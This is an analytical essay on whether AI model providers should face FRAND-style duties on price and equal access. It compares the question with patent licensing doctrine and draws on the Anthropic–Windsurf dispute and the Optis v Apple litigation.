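Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5, which is far more capable, costs $4 and $20, or 73 percent less. If a regulator had taken a year to set a fair price for the older model, the price would have been ready around the time customers stopped wanting that model.

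Customers who need the best model haven't always benefited. Yotta Labs notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at twice the list price of its previous flagship while halving the prices of its cheaper models. Google's introductory prices for Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. Still, a price cap would be a clumsy remedy. A cap high enough to allow for errors in estimating costs might rarely constrain prices, and it could give providers a price to settle on without communicating.

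Providers can also cite their losses as evidence that customers pay less than the full cost of the service, and so that the price is reasonable. Ramzanali and Rajan, who favour regulation, acknowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic have lost billions of dollars in a year. But a company can lose money overall while charging more than the full cost of an existing model. If the invented provider sold 1,000 trillion tokens at $8 per million, it would cover its running and development costs and have $1 billion left. If it then spent $10 billion on its next model, it would report a loss of $9 billion. That loss wouldn't settle whether current customers should pay for the next model, which is another question about how to divide costs.

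Taffet and Carroll make the familiar argument that platform companies will invest less if they can't earn a sufficient return. Besanson rejects prices based on cost plus a fixed return because they reduce innovation, though they are simple and easy to verify. Both concerns are reasonable, but a regulator could allow a generous return. A better argument against a low cap comes from Besanson's formal model, which predicts that a provider will serve its rivals worse when it earns less from them.

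A low cap on the access price can give the provider a reason to degrade a rival's service, as the coding example shows. Suppose a rival sells a better tool for $40 and pays the provider $30 per customer for access that costs $6 to supply. The provider earns $24 from each of the rival's customers but only $9 from each of its own subscribers, so it has good reason to keep the rival's service running well. If a regulator capped the access price at $10, the provider would earn just $4 from each of the rival's customers, and it would make more money if they got tired of slow answers and switched to its own tool. The regulator would then have to monitor service quality much more closely for the lower price to be worth having.

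At $15, the highest price that passes the margin test, the provider earns $9 whether it sells its own tool or sells access to a rival. Economists call this the efficient component pricing rule. It removes the immediate reason to sabotage a rival but doesn't keep prices low. If the provider could charge $50 for its own tool, the rule would let it charge rivals $45 for access.

Both proposals accept that limitation. Besanson would let providers price strategically as long as they didn't charge competitors more than other customers or punish customers for also using another provider. Ramzanali and Rajan model their main rule on section 202 of the US Communications Act, which forbids unreasonable discrimination, but leave out section 201's requirement that charges be just and reasonable. Leaving out that requirement seems right while three strong providers compete and models change every few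 months, but either proposal would work better with a margin test. The draft law would also make providers publish all their discounts, which would help a startup discover that it was paying too much. But with so few sellers, each provider could also see exactly how large a discount its competitors were willing to give, so a confidential report to the regulator might be safer.

The case for not regulating the price level is weakest for businesses that can't switch providers. If a provider doubled its API prices for everyone and raised the price of its own coding tool to match, a startup that had built its product around that provider's model would have little protection under either proposal.

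## Equal treatment of customers, rivals and the provider's own products

Both proposals would require a provider to treat similar customers alike, as FRAND does, but neither would cap its prices. In patent licensing this rule is limited, because a patent owner can offer one phone maker a lower price without having to offer it to everyone else. The limited rule works for patents because a license is a permission, which is equally good whoever holds it, but a model provider can charge a rival's coding tool the same price as other customers and still give it worse service.

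### A fair rate for all or the best rate for all

In July 2016 the patent owner Unwired Planet licensed Samsung at a much lower worldwide rate than the English High Court later set for Huawei. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, Huawei argued that a non-discriminatory licence had to match Samsung's.

Suppose the fair royalty is 10 cents per phone and Samsung pays 4. On Huawei's reading, which the trial judge called "hard-edged", Huawei would also pay 4 cents unless an objective reason justified treating the two companies differently. On the "general" reading, the patent owner must offer everyone a rate of 10 cents but may still let Samsung pay 4.

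The courts accepted that Samsung and Huawei were similarly situated, but all three levels chose the general reading of non-discrimination. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" is a single requirement to offer a fair market price to anyone. It relied partly on ETSI's 1993 draft policy, which would have let a licensee claim any clearly better terms that the patent owner gave someone else in comparable circumstances. ETSI removed that clause in 1994, and the court declined to reinstate it.

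A patent owner may also have business reasons to charge one company less than others. Unwired Planet was short of money in 2016, and its new owner wanted a good relationship with Samsung. If every company were entitled to the lowest price given to any of them, a struggling owner could hardly raise cash by offering a discount without permanently devaluing its patents. It also couldn't reward the first company to sign, because that company's competitors would get the same discount later. The Supreme Court thought competition law was the better way to deal with price differences that harmed competition.

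Under the hard-edged reading, a model provider that gave one bank a 40 percent discount would have to offer the same discount to every similar customer, so it would probably stop giving such discounts. Under the general reading, a provider that sells to everyone at a reasonable list price has done most of what FRAND requires. It could also give its own coding tool faster service than it sells to anyone else, as long as the service it sold to others was fair. The AI proposals forbid this, so on quality of service they are closer to the hard-edged reading, which the courts rejected.

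### License to all or access to all

A phone maker usually buys its radio chip from another company, and both the chip and the phone may use the same patent. Lawyers disagree about whether the patent owner must license every company that asks, including the chipmaker ("license to all"), or only ensure that somebody can make and sell compliant phones ("access to all").

The dispute is mostly about money, because a 1 percent royalty is $10 on a $1,000 phone but 10 cents on a $10 chip. Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, a patent owner that has licensed the chip generally can't collect again from the company that puts the chip in a phone.

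In *License to All or Access to All?*, Layne-Farrar and Stark (2020) defend access to all, under which a patent owner can license phone makers and not sue chipmakers, who then make their chips without paying. Layne-Farrar and Stark argue that a component's price can understate an invention's value. For example, a method of saving battery life may use several sensors, the processor and the screen, so no single part contains all of its benefit. If patent owners could collect only from chipmakers with thin profit margins, they would earn too little and invest less in new standards.

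The best argument for license to all is that phone-level royalties can charge for things the patent owner didn't invent. If two phones contain the same chip but one sells for $300 and the other for $1,000 because of its brand and camera, a 1 percent royalty is $3 on the first and $10 on the second. Boushie and Brown-Hruska, in *Economic Analysis of Market Licensing v. OEM Restricted Licensing*, add that chipmakers understand the technology better and are easier to negotiate with. A handful of companies make Wi-Fi chips, while thousands make products that contain them. A patent owner that chooses to negotiate with thousands of companies instead of a handful presumably expects higher royalties. Qualcomm, which sells chips as well as licensing patents, chose to license phone makers rather than competing chipmakers, and its executives considered this "humongously more" lucrative.

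Stark's law firm represented Qualcomm, and a technology trade association funded Boushie and Brown-Hruska. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Boushie and Brown-Hruska too accept that licensing only component makers could underpay patent owners.

Whether a patent holder must license rival chipmakers depends largely on the standards body's policy. ETSI asks for licences to make equipment that fully complies with the standard, and Layne-Farrar and Stark point out that a chip alone doesn't fully comply. The policy of the IEEE, which develops the Wi-Fi standards, expressly includes components and requires licences for an unrestricted number of applicants. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), a US federal appeals court held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license rival chipmakers.

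Access to all is much less useful to an AI startup than to a chipmaker. The chipmaker can still make chips without a licence if the patent owner doesn't sue, but a promise from Anthropic not to sue wouldn't let a coding tool run Claude, because somebody has to process the tool's requests. The provider could argue that programmers still have access to the model through Claude Code or their own API accounts, and that no particular startup needs to sell it to them. If that were enough to comply with the duty, a provider could shut out every competing application. A duty meant to protect independent applications therefore has to be closer to license to all.

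### When a provider gains from serving rivals badly

A provider can disadvantage a rival by refusing it access or by giving it poor service. Besanson and Celani think poor service is more likely, and it is harder to prove than an outright refusal. The provider can slow the rival's requests, withhold a feature or, if its chatbot chooses which outside tools to use, send users elsewhere. It may prefer a weak rival to none at all. Besanson and Celani cite economic research in which a dominant company does best by keeping its rivals "living but not thriving", because a range of weak applications makes its platform more attractive without threatening its own products.

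Besanson's formal model shows when this would pay. A provider chooses how well to serve its own application and how well to serve rivals that buy API access. The most profitable gap between the two is:

Δq* = (1/γ) × {α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q}

The symbols mean the following:

- Δq* is the quality of service that the provider gives its own application minus the quality it gives each rival, on a scale from 0 to 1.
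- γ measures how steeply the cost of better service rises.
- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service.
- m is the provider's profit margin on its own application.
- s_U is the market share of the provider's application, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the price of API access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market and buys access.
- η measures how strongly that probability depends on quality. If η is 0.5, service that is 1 percent better makes entry half a percent more likely.
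- q is the quality of service that each rival gets.

The first part of the expression in braces is what the provider gains from unequal service. In it, (1 − s_U) represents users its own application attracts when it works better, and s represents users it keeps because a rival's application works worse. The second part, pρη/q, is the API revenue the provider loses when poor service discourages rivals.

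Suppose α is 0.75, m is 2, s_U is 0.4, s is 0.1 and γ is 1, and that p, ρ and η multiply to 0.12. The first part is 0.75 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.42. The provider also chooses q, so q has to satisfy a second equation, q = 0.12/q − 0.06, where 0.06 is α·m·s_U·s. That gives a q of about 0.318. The lost revenue is then 0.12/0.318, or about 0.378, and the gap is about 0.04. If the margin doubles and the market shares stay the same, the gap is ten times as large:

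| Margin on the provider's application | Quality for its own application | Quality for rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Service to rivals falls only a little. Most of the gap arises because the provider now has reason to spend much more on its own application. A regulator that saw only the gap might suspect sabotage. The provider could also comply with a parity rule by making its own product worse, which would help nobody.

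Market shares would not stay the same in practice. Under the pricing rule in Besanson's model, the margin equals 1/(1 − s_U), so a provider with 40 percent of the market has a margin of about 1.67. At that margin, rivals get slightly better service under the formula than the provider's own application does, so the small gap in the first row disappears. A margin of 4 would require a 75 percent share.

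The model also has only one provider, whereas a startup can often move to another. Besanson uses a single number, η, to cover rivals that close, leave the provider or split their requests between providers. In the model, all rivals are identical and users choose according to logit demand, a standard formula in which people who leave one application spread over the others in proportion to their popularity. But programmers who gave up on a coding tool would presumably choose another coding tool.

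Besanson also didn't estimate the inputs from data on actual service, and the gaps reported for individual companies don't seem to follow from the equation. For Google, Besanson lists an α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and a γ of 1. Market shares can't add up to more than 1, so with these inputs the first part of the equation can't exceed 0.16, and subtracting lost revenue would lower the result further, yet the reported gap is 0.27. The equation helps explain what makes discrimination tempting, but it isn't evidence that Google or anyone else discriminates.

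Its main prediction, that a provider discriminates more when its own application is more profitable, doesn't depend on those inputs. It suggests that Anthropic has little reason to favor its consumer chatbot over API customers, who bring in most of its revenue. Discrimination is more likely in coding tools, though Besanson knew of no public evidence in April 2026 that Claude Code got better treatment than its rivals.

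In an extension of the model, a provider may treat everyone equally while startups are deciding where to build, then let the service it gives them deteriorate until they are barely better off staying than paying to switch. A regulator that checked only when the API launched would miss the decline.

### What the proposed rules would forbid

The sample statute by Ramzanali and Rajan contains a general ban on unreasonable discrimination among similarly situated customers, which covers charges, access, speed, rate limits, reliability and the versions on offer. The ban applies to customers that the provider owns, partners with or has invested in, and to customers that have invested in the provider. Anthropic would therefore have to treat its Claude Code division like any other customer.

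Besides favouritism with scarce computing power, the statute bans making customers buy an unrelated product to get the model, and charging them for switching to another model or using several at once. A provider also couldn't use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. For example, if a provider learned from a startup's traffic that hospitals were suddenly buying the startup's transcription tool, it couldn't use that knowledge to plan its own.

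Providers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for refusing service and their rules for deciding whose requests come first. They could still refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or on sanctions lists, obey court orders, and respond to fraud or security incidents.

The statute's definition of a foundation model is too broad. It covers almost any software that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a spam filter. More importantly, the statute doesn't define "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan also leave open who would enforce the law, mentioning the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission, state attorneys general and private lawsuits as possibilities.

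Besanson and Celani propose three duties that would apply only to companies that meet their test for gatekeepers. A provider may not give its own products materially better quality of service than it gives similarly situated customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. When its AI system chooses between outside tools, the provider must record which tools were eligible, which one the system selected and whether a business relationship affected the choice. It must also offer similarly situated buyers non-discriminatory terms, with a fast way to settle disputes. Besanson later added a fourth duty for restricted models.

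Limiting the duties to gatekeepers spares small providers, which the sample statute would cover from the day they opened an API. But a startup dealing with a large provider would have no rights until that provider was designated a gatekeeper.

### How an auditor would look for unequal service

The effectiveness of a quality-of-service rule depends on how well service is measured. Besanson proposes paired requests, in which an auditor sends the same prompt through the provider's own application and the public API at the same time of day, then compares the delays, errors and refusals. The auditor repeats this for months across regions and pricing tiers, and accounts for volume discounts and published limits.

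The comparison focuses on the slowest requests, because an average can hide them. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating when the 95th or 99th percentile of delay, or the rate of refusals, differs by more than 15 percent over seven days and the provider has no documented reason. If 95 percent of requests from the provider's own tool finish within 4 seconds, the same share of API customers' requests should finish within 4.6 seconds.

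The auditor wouldn't object to a gap within that tolerance, but it could still hurt a rival. A coding agent may send hundreds of requests one after another, so if each request were 14 percent slower, a job that takes the provider's own tool 30 minutes would take a rival's about 34, and a programmer might well notice.

It is also difficult to make the two requests identical. The provider's application may add its own instructions, search a collection of documents, reuse stored text or choose the best of several answers, so the results would differ even with the same model and equal priority. The provider's software may also be faster simply because it runs in the same building as the model. Besanson would have the auditor match instructions and document searches on both sides but keep any privileged access to tools in the comparison, since the provider may be favouring itself through that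 access.

Capacity shortages also make the results harder to interpret. At an event in May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got something closer to eightyfold. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, which reported the remark, raises the possibility that limited capacity explains several changes that had annoyed developers. If API service slowed during a shortage, an auditor would need to know whether Claude Code had slowed too and, if not, whether Anthropic had protected it on purpose.

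Better statistics wouldn't help an auditor detect discrimination against a single competitor, because the auditor sees only how its own API account is treated. A provider could slow one competitor's requests while serving everyone else, including the auditor, normally. Catching this would require the competitor's logs and the provider's records of how it ordered requests in the queue. Besanson and Celani say their basic audit needs no private user data, but investigating a complaint would probably require more access.

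### Anthropic and Windsurf

In the best-known dispute over model access, Anthropic openly cut off the coding tool Windsurf, so no audit was needed to discover it. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May that the two companies had agreed on a deal. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, it didn't give Windsurf direct access. The American Bazaar contrasts this with Anthropic's treatment of competing coding tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot.

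On June 3 Windsurf announced that it was also losing nearly all the capacity it got directly from Anthropic for three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 that reasons longer. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), the company had some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It removed these models from its free plan and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf and pay Anthropic directly.

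Anthropic cited both capacity and Windsurf's link to OpenAI as reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Jared Kaplan confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason and said that Anthropic was already adding capacity with Amazon.

Later events support that order of importance. On July 14, when OpenAI was no longer set to buy Windsurf, the chief executive of Cognition, the maker of Devin and Windsurf's new owner, promised that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have added some capacity in the six weeks since the cut-off, but enough is unlikely to have become available in the same week that Windsurf changed hands.

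Ramzanali and Wheeler describe the episode as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" against a downstream competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Anthropic had another reason to hold Windsurf back, because Anthropic sells Claude Code. The evidence better fits Kaplan's explanation, that Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would hardly have kept supplying Cursor or restored Windsurf's access under the owner of Devin, since both also compete with Claude Code. Startups had good reason to worry either way, since a customer that had broken no rule lost its main supplier because of who might buy it.

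An equal-treatment rule would have protected Windsurf only if it was similarly situated to Cursor and the others. It bought the same service for the same kind of product. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that it was also still independent as far as the public knew. Anthropic could answer that a company about to join OpenAI wasn't a comparable long-term customer. Computing power reserved for Windsurf might soon have no buyer, and information Anthropic shared with it about upcoming models might reach OpenAI.

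Those concerns could justify a shorter contract, prepayment or less advance information about new models, but they don't seem to justify ending ordinary access to models already on sale. A patent owner that has made a FRAND commitment can't refuse Samsung a licence for being a competitor, and a duty on model providers would achieve little if they could refuse a customer over its ties to a competitor. The capacity argument would be stronger if Anthropic had reduced every coding tool's allowance by the same proportion instead of removing nearly all of one tool's allowance.

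Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have prevented the cut-off. That is the better reading, but the statute doesn't define "similarly situated", so Anthropic would have had a serious argument against it. Anthropic might have won on the access-to-all view, because programmers could still use Claude inside Windsurf through their own accounts. However, Windsurf could no longer offer these models in its own plans on the same terms as before.

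Existing American law would probably have helped less. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court held a ski company liable for ending a joint ticket with a smaller competitor, because it had given up short-term profits to weaken that competitor. Anthropic also ended an existing arrangement, but if capacity was really short, it could sell the same computing power to someone else without giving up profits. A court would also first have to find that Anthropic had monopoly power.

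According to Ramzanali and Rajan, in January 2026 Anthropic stopped Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, from using Claude through Cursor, a direct customer that kept its own access. A rule that covers only an API's direct customers might not protect those customers' own customers. However, xAI also develops rival models, and providers commonly restrict what such companies may do with their services.

### The case against mandatory neutrality

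The main arguments against an equal-treatment rule for models come from older disputes over patents, platforms and monopolies. One is that regulation, whether of service or price, could discourage companies from investing. Another is that a provider that had to give rivals every advantage its own product gets might delay opening a new model to outsiders, or never open it. Layne-Farrar and Stark similarly expect underpaid patent owners to keep their best inventions out of standards.

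Patents provide some evidence against this. Boushie and Brown-Hruska cite a study of two standards bodies that adopted stricter rules for patent owners, one of which ended royalties altogether. The study found no statistically significant fall in participation or innovation. But contributing to a standard costs far less than training a frontier model, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

Besanson partly agrees with the critics. In the formal analysis, perfect neutrality isn't the best policy if providers invest more when they can profit from their own applications. Besanson therefore suggests tolerating gaps of 10 to 15 percent, though the range doesn't come from the equations. Besanson considers the cost of monitoring the proposal's main drawback. A small provider might spend more proving its neutrality than its customers gain from the rule.

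Unequal terms can also benefit customers. A provider may give a university laboratory free credits, or offer a startup a low price for its first year. If similar customers could demand the same terms, the provider might withdraw these offers, and the smallest customers would probably lose most. A rule against "unreasonable" discrimination could allow such offers, but a provider wouldn't know for certain which ones were allowed until a court or regulator had decided some cases.

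Finally, critics can argue that customers who can switch providers don't need the rule. They can point to Windsurf, which offered other models throughout and regained direct access to Claude within six weeks, without help from any regulator. But Windsurf regained access only after a change of owner, and VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* reports that its product had become unstable and that other partners had backed away. European regulators have also been cautious so far. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI.

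These objections are strongest against a duty to provide identical service, which would be costly to check and might discourage improvements. They are much weaker against a simple notice period. Neither proposal sets a minimum notice period. Windsurf had less than a week to replace its most important models, and said the short notice was why it couldn't meet demand. If Anthropic had been free to choose its customers but had to give them 90 days' notice, Windsurf would still have had Claude on the day Cognition bought it.

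## Hold-up and hold-out

Notice matters most to a customer that has built its product around one supplier and can't leave quickly. If the supplier can cut that customer off next week, it can charge more for the service because the customer depends on it. Patent lawyers call this hold-up. The opposite problem, hold-out, arises when a manufacturer uses a patented technology while delaying or refusing payment. English courts see the FRAND system as protecting manufacturers from hold-up and patent owners from hold-out. Model access upsets that balance, because a provider can stop serving a customer without going to court.

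### How each side gains by waiting

Suppose engineers are choosing between two ways to encode a radio signal. One is patented, and the other is unpatented but would add 10 cents to the cost of each phone. A phone maker would pay the patent owner at most 10 cents per phone, and if the two bargain equally well, they settle on 5 cents.

The engineers then put the patented method into the standard, and manufacturers design their chips around it. Switching to the other method would now cost $5 a phone. A phone maker would pay up to $5 to avoid the switch, and an equal split gives the patent owner $2.50, even though the invention is no better than before. A FRAND royalty should stay close to the earlier price.

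Hold-out can be profitable because the company using a patent may never have to pay for it. Suppose the ordinary royalty is $1 a phone and a phone maker has sold 10 million phones. If it signs a licence, it pays $10 million. If it waits, the patent owner may run out of money or lose in court. If the phone maker thinks it has a 50 percent chance of ever paying, and expects a court to order no more than the ordinary $1, its average cost is $5 million. Spending $3 million on lawyers would bring that to $8 million, which is still less than the cost of the licence. Three years' interest at 5 percent would add only about $0.8 million.

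An injunction, a court order to stop selling the phones, makes it much riskier for a phone maker to delay taking a license (hold-out). It also lets the patent owner demand $2.50 for an invention worth 10 cents (hold-up). Most of the argument over hold-up and hold-out is about how readily courts should grant injunctions.

### What the threat of an injunction adds

*Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) presents the best-known theory of patent hold-up. It considers a manufacturer that is already selling a product when a patent owner accuses it of infringement. If the two can't agree, the owner sues. If the owner wins, the court bans the product, and the two negotiate again with the ban in place. Each side's expectations about that second negotiation affect what it will accept in the first.

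The royalty depends on six quantities, shown here with invented values:

- **V** is what the patented feature adds per unit, compared with the next best alternative: $1.
- **M** is the manufacturer's profit margin per unit: $10.
- **θ** is the probability that a court finds the patent valid and infringed: 0.5.
- **C** is the cost of redesigning the product, as a fraction of the feature's total value: 1, or $1 per unit.
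- **L** is the fraction of sales the manufacturer loses while the product is off the market: 0.1.
- **B** is the fraction of the gains from a deal that the patent owner captures: 0.5.

Lemley and Shapiro's benchmark for a fair royalty is θ × B × V, which here is 25 cents. V is the value the feature adds, B is the patent owner's share of that value, and θ is the probability that the patent is valid and infringed.

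Now suppose the owner has won its injunction. Without a deal, the manufacturer has to pay for the redesign, loses a tenth of its sales and earns only $9 on each of the rest. That leaves it with 0.9 × $9 − $1, or $7.10, for every unit it had planned to sell. With the feature it would make $10 before royalties, so a deal is worth $2.90 and the owner gets half, $1.45. Before the trial the owner has only an even chance of reaching this position, so the two settle for about 72.5 cents, nearly three times the benchmark. If one ignores legal costs and sales made during the lawsuit, the general formula is:

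**royalty = θ × B × [V + C × V + L × (M − V)]**

Only the first term in the brackets is payment for the invention. The second reflects the cost of the redesign, and the third reflects the profit lost in the meantime, which can be large even if the feature is trivial. The owner of a doubtful patent benefits too. If the owner had a 10% chance of winning, the benchmark would be 5 cents and the settlement 14.5 cents.

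Lemley and Shapiro find that courts can reduce hold-up by delaying an injunction until the manufacturer has had time to redesign. In the example, the delay eliminates the lost sales and lowers the settlement to 50 cents, which is still above 25 cents because the redesign costs money. Knowing about the patent from the start doesn't fully protect the manufacturer, since nobody can be sure that a patent is valid until a court has ruled.

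The example involves one patent that the manufacturer can design around. Lemley and Shapiro expressly exclude portfolio licences, which are the usual kind in mobile telephony. A phone maker can't design around an essential patent and still comply with the standard, so an injunction would threaten its entire $10 margin. An owner of many such patents also needs to win on only one of them. Without a FRAND commitment, that owner would therefore have more bargaining power than the patent owner in the example.

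### When many owners charge for one product

Royalty stacking occurs when many patent owners charge royalties on the same product and the total is excessive. Part of the problem is simple addition. If fifty owners each get 72.5 cents instead of 25, the phone maker pays $36.25 instead of $12.50.

A second effect, which economists have known about since the nineteenth century, is that total royalties are higher when several owners hold the patents a product needs than when one owner holds them all. Suppose manufacturers sell 100 million phones if royalties are zero, and a million fewer for every dollar of total royalty per phone. A single owner of all the patents would charge $50, sell licences for 50 million phones and collect $2.5 billion. If nine separate owners each hold patents that every phone needs, each does best by charging $10, given what the others charge. The total is then $90,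 manufacturers sell only 10 million phones, and the nine owners together collect $900 million. This happens because each owner ignores the sales the others lose because of its royalty. Consumers and patent owners would all be better off if the owners licensed their patents together at $50, which is why Lemley and Shapiro want competition authorities to consider the benefits patent pools can bring.

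Lemley and Shapiro also studied American court awards and found that judges already set somewhat lower rates for inventions that cover one component of a product. They thought this helped but didn't solve the problem.

### The replies to the theory

Sidak (2008), in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, disputes Lemley and Shapiro's main result, that the threat of an injunction often pushes royalties above the benchmark. He also argues that they ignore the harm from limiting injunctions, since patent owners who can't count on them may earn less and invent less. Buyers would notice the lower royalties but not the inventions that companies decided not to pursue.

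The law professor John Golden warned that weaker injunctions would distort markets for innovation. Lemley and Shapiro (2007) answered in *Reply* that the distortion comes from hold-up, and that patent owners should get compensation for their losses. Neither side can settle this by logic, because the answer depends on how strongly research responds to royalties.

Galetovic and Haber's *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory* (2017) argues that the theory confuses hold-up with monopoly pricing. In hold-up, a seller exploits an investment that the buyer has already made and can't recover, whereas a monopolist can charge a high price even to buyers who have invested nothing. A phone maker designing its tenth 4G phone knows that it will have to pay royalties and roughly how much, so a high royalty may reflect monopoly power more than hold-up. The distinction is a good one, but a FRAND commitment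 is supposed to restrain the price in either case.

Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP paid for Lemley and Shapiro's research, and all of them would benefit from lower royalties. Shapiro later gave expert evidence for Apple in *Optis v Apple*. These ties don't make the algebra wrong, but the model shows only that an injunction could inflate royalties, and evidence is needed to establish how often that happens.

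### Whether hold-up shows up in prices

In *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up* (2015), Galetovic, Haber and Levine looked for the effects of hold-up in American price statistics. If owners of essential patents were taking the rewards of other companies' innovation, products that depend on those patents should improve more slowly than similar products that don't. They measured improvement by how fast quality-adjusted prices fell. If a phone costs the same as last year's but is 20 percent better, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 17 percent.

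IPWatchdog's *No Empirical Evidence that Standard Essential Patents Hold-Up Innovation* (2015) describes a comparison of prices in industries that rely on standard-essential patents, industries that don't, and electricity distribution, a textbook case of hold-up. The industries that relied on these patents had the fastest quality-adjusted price declines in the American economy. The data were mainly consumer prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with producer prices used for goods that mostly businesses buy, such as computers. For some products, the data covered 1951 to 2013.

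Galetovic and colleagues' second test used court decisions that weakened patent owners. American courts granted an injunction almost automatically to an owner who proved infringement until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006. If hold-up had been slowing innovation in industries that rely on essential patents, innovation there should have sped up afterwards. They found no sign that it did.

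Hartline and Barblan (2016), in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, reached a similar conclusion about 3G and 4G phones, where the theory predicts the worst stacking. They found none of the predicted harm to competition in the market data and concluded that regulators were trying to fix a problem nobody had shown to exist.

The obvious objection is that nobody can observe the same industry without hold-up. Compass Lexecon (2022), a consultancy whose survey presents Galetovic's work favourably, acknowledges that supporters of hold-up theory make this point. Suppose phone prices fall by 15 percent a year and would have fallen by 18 percent without hold-up. They would still be falling faster than the prices of nearly every other product, but consumers would be losing a great deal. Companies also tend to write technical standards for electronics, where chips improve quickly for reasons unrelated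 to patents, so comparing industries isn't very informative.

The test around the 2006 ruling is better because it compares the same industries before and after the ruling. But the ruling bound only American courts, so owners of patents on worldwide standards could still threaten injunctions elsewhere. Hold-up may also move money from phone makers to patent owners without slowing innovation enough to show in national statistics. The study is good evidence against the claim that hold-up was crippling the phone industry, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular manufacturer overpaid.

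Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018) measured royalties more directly in *An Estimate of the Average Cumulative Royalty Yield in the World Mobile Phone Industry*. They divided the royalties patent owners received by the value of all phones sold, and got about 3.4 percent for 2016. That is far below the stronger predictions of stacking, and also below the 5 to 10 percent that Japanese and American courts have considered reasonable for all the patents in a standard.

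But an average of 3.4 percent is consistent with modest royalties, and also with widespread hold-out combined with high royalties for the companies that do pay. The average includes phones whose makers paid nothing. If the makers of half the phones by value paid no royalties, the rest paid an average of 6.8 percent. The average also leaves out the value of patents that companies license to each other instead of paying cash.

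### How common hold-out is

Hold-out is harder to measure, because a company that disputes a patent doesn't report an unpaid royalty. Barnett and O'Connor (2023) present the patent owners' side in *Intellectual Property and Competition Policy in Global Wireless Markets* and treat unlicensed use as common. By their figures, four or five companies supply more than 80 percent of the most important technology, and more than a thousand use it. No single court can enforce a patent worldwide, so an owner has to pursue each unwilling company country by country. Barnett and O'Connor describe the incentives convincingly, but they don't establish how many companies hold out or how much those companies owe.

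The 80 percent discount that ZTE in effect gave Apple on past sales gives some idea of how much delay can be worth to a phone maker. ZTE needed cash, so the discount can't all be attributed to hold-out. But whatever the cause, phone makers that expect such discounts have a reason to sell first and negotiate later.

The UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Optis* may have made long delays more attractive, because the usual six-year limit on claims now covers past sales under a FRAND licence, as Comparative Patent Remedies explains. A patent owner that negotiates for eight years before suing may now get nothing for the first two. It can protect itself by suing sooner, but that adds litigation.

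### Both problems in one case

The *Optis* judgments describe both hold-up and hold-out in unusual detail, and Apple appears on both sides. Qualcomm had Apple "over a barrel", in the Supreme Court's words, by withholding 5G chips, and they signed their licence two days before a crucial deadline for the iPhone launch.

The Court of Appeal's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd* (2025) indicates roughly how much Apple paid Qualcomm. The trial judge had used 19 licences to estimate the annual price of all the essential patents. Leaving out Qualcomm's licence reduced the average to between half and two thirds of its previous level. Some of the difference may reflect the quality of Qualcomm's patents, but the English courts agreed that the licence was no guide to a fair price.

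Optis had leverage over smaller companies. The trial judge found that it could put significant pressure on most of its licensees to get the deal it wanted. If every owner of essential patents had charged the same rate, the total would have been well above 30 percent of the price of a phone, and the judge concluded that no manufacturer could have stayed in business. Apple's own licences implied a total of between 3 and 8 percent.

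Those lower figures were suspect for the opposite reason. Apple negotiated under rules it called its Framework. The rules required owners to license patent by patent and based the royalty on the radio chip, without counting the value of the standard itself.

The first rule can make negotiations almost endless. Based on the trial judge's data, Optis held about 0.38 percent of some 22,000 essential patents, or about 84 patents. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*, the technical trials and appeals established that Apple had infringed six of the seven patents Optis asserted. Litigating the whole portfolio at seven patents a round would take twelve rounds.

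The second rule lowers the price. Apple argued at trial that at most $5 of profit per phone was available to pay royalties. If all the patent owners had to share that $5, Optis would get about 1.9 cents per phone. The trial judge rejected the limit, and the Court of Appeal later awarded Optis 15 cents per phone, which Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) translates into about $40 per phone for all the owners together.

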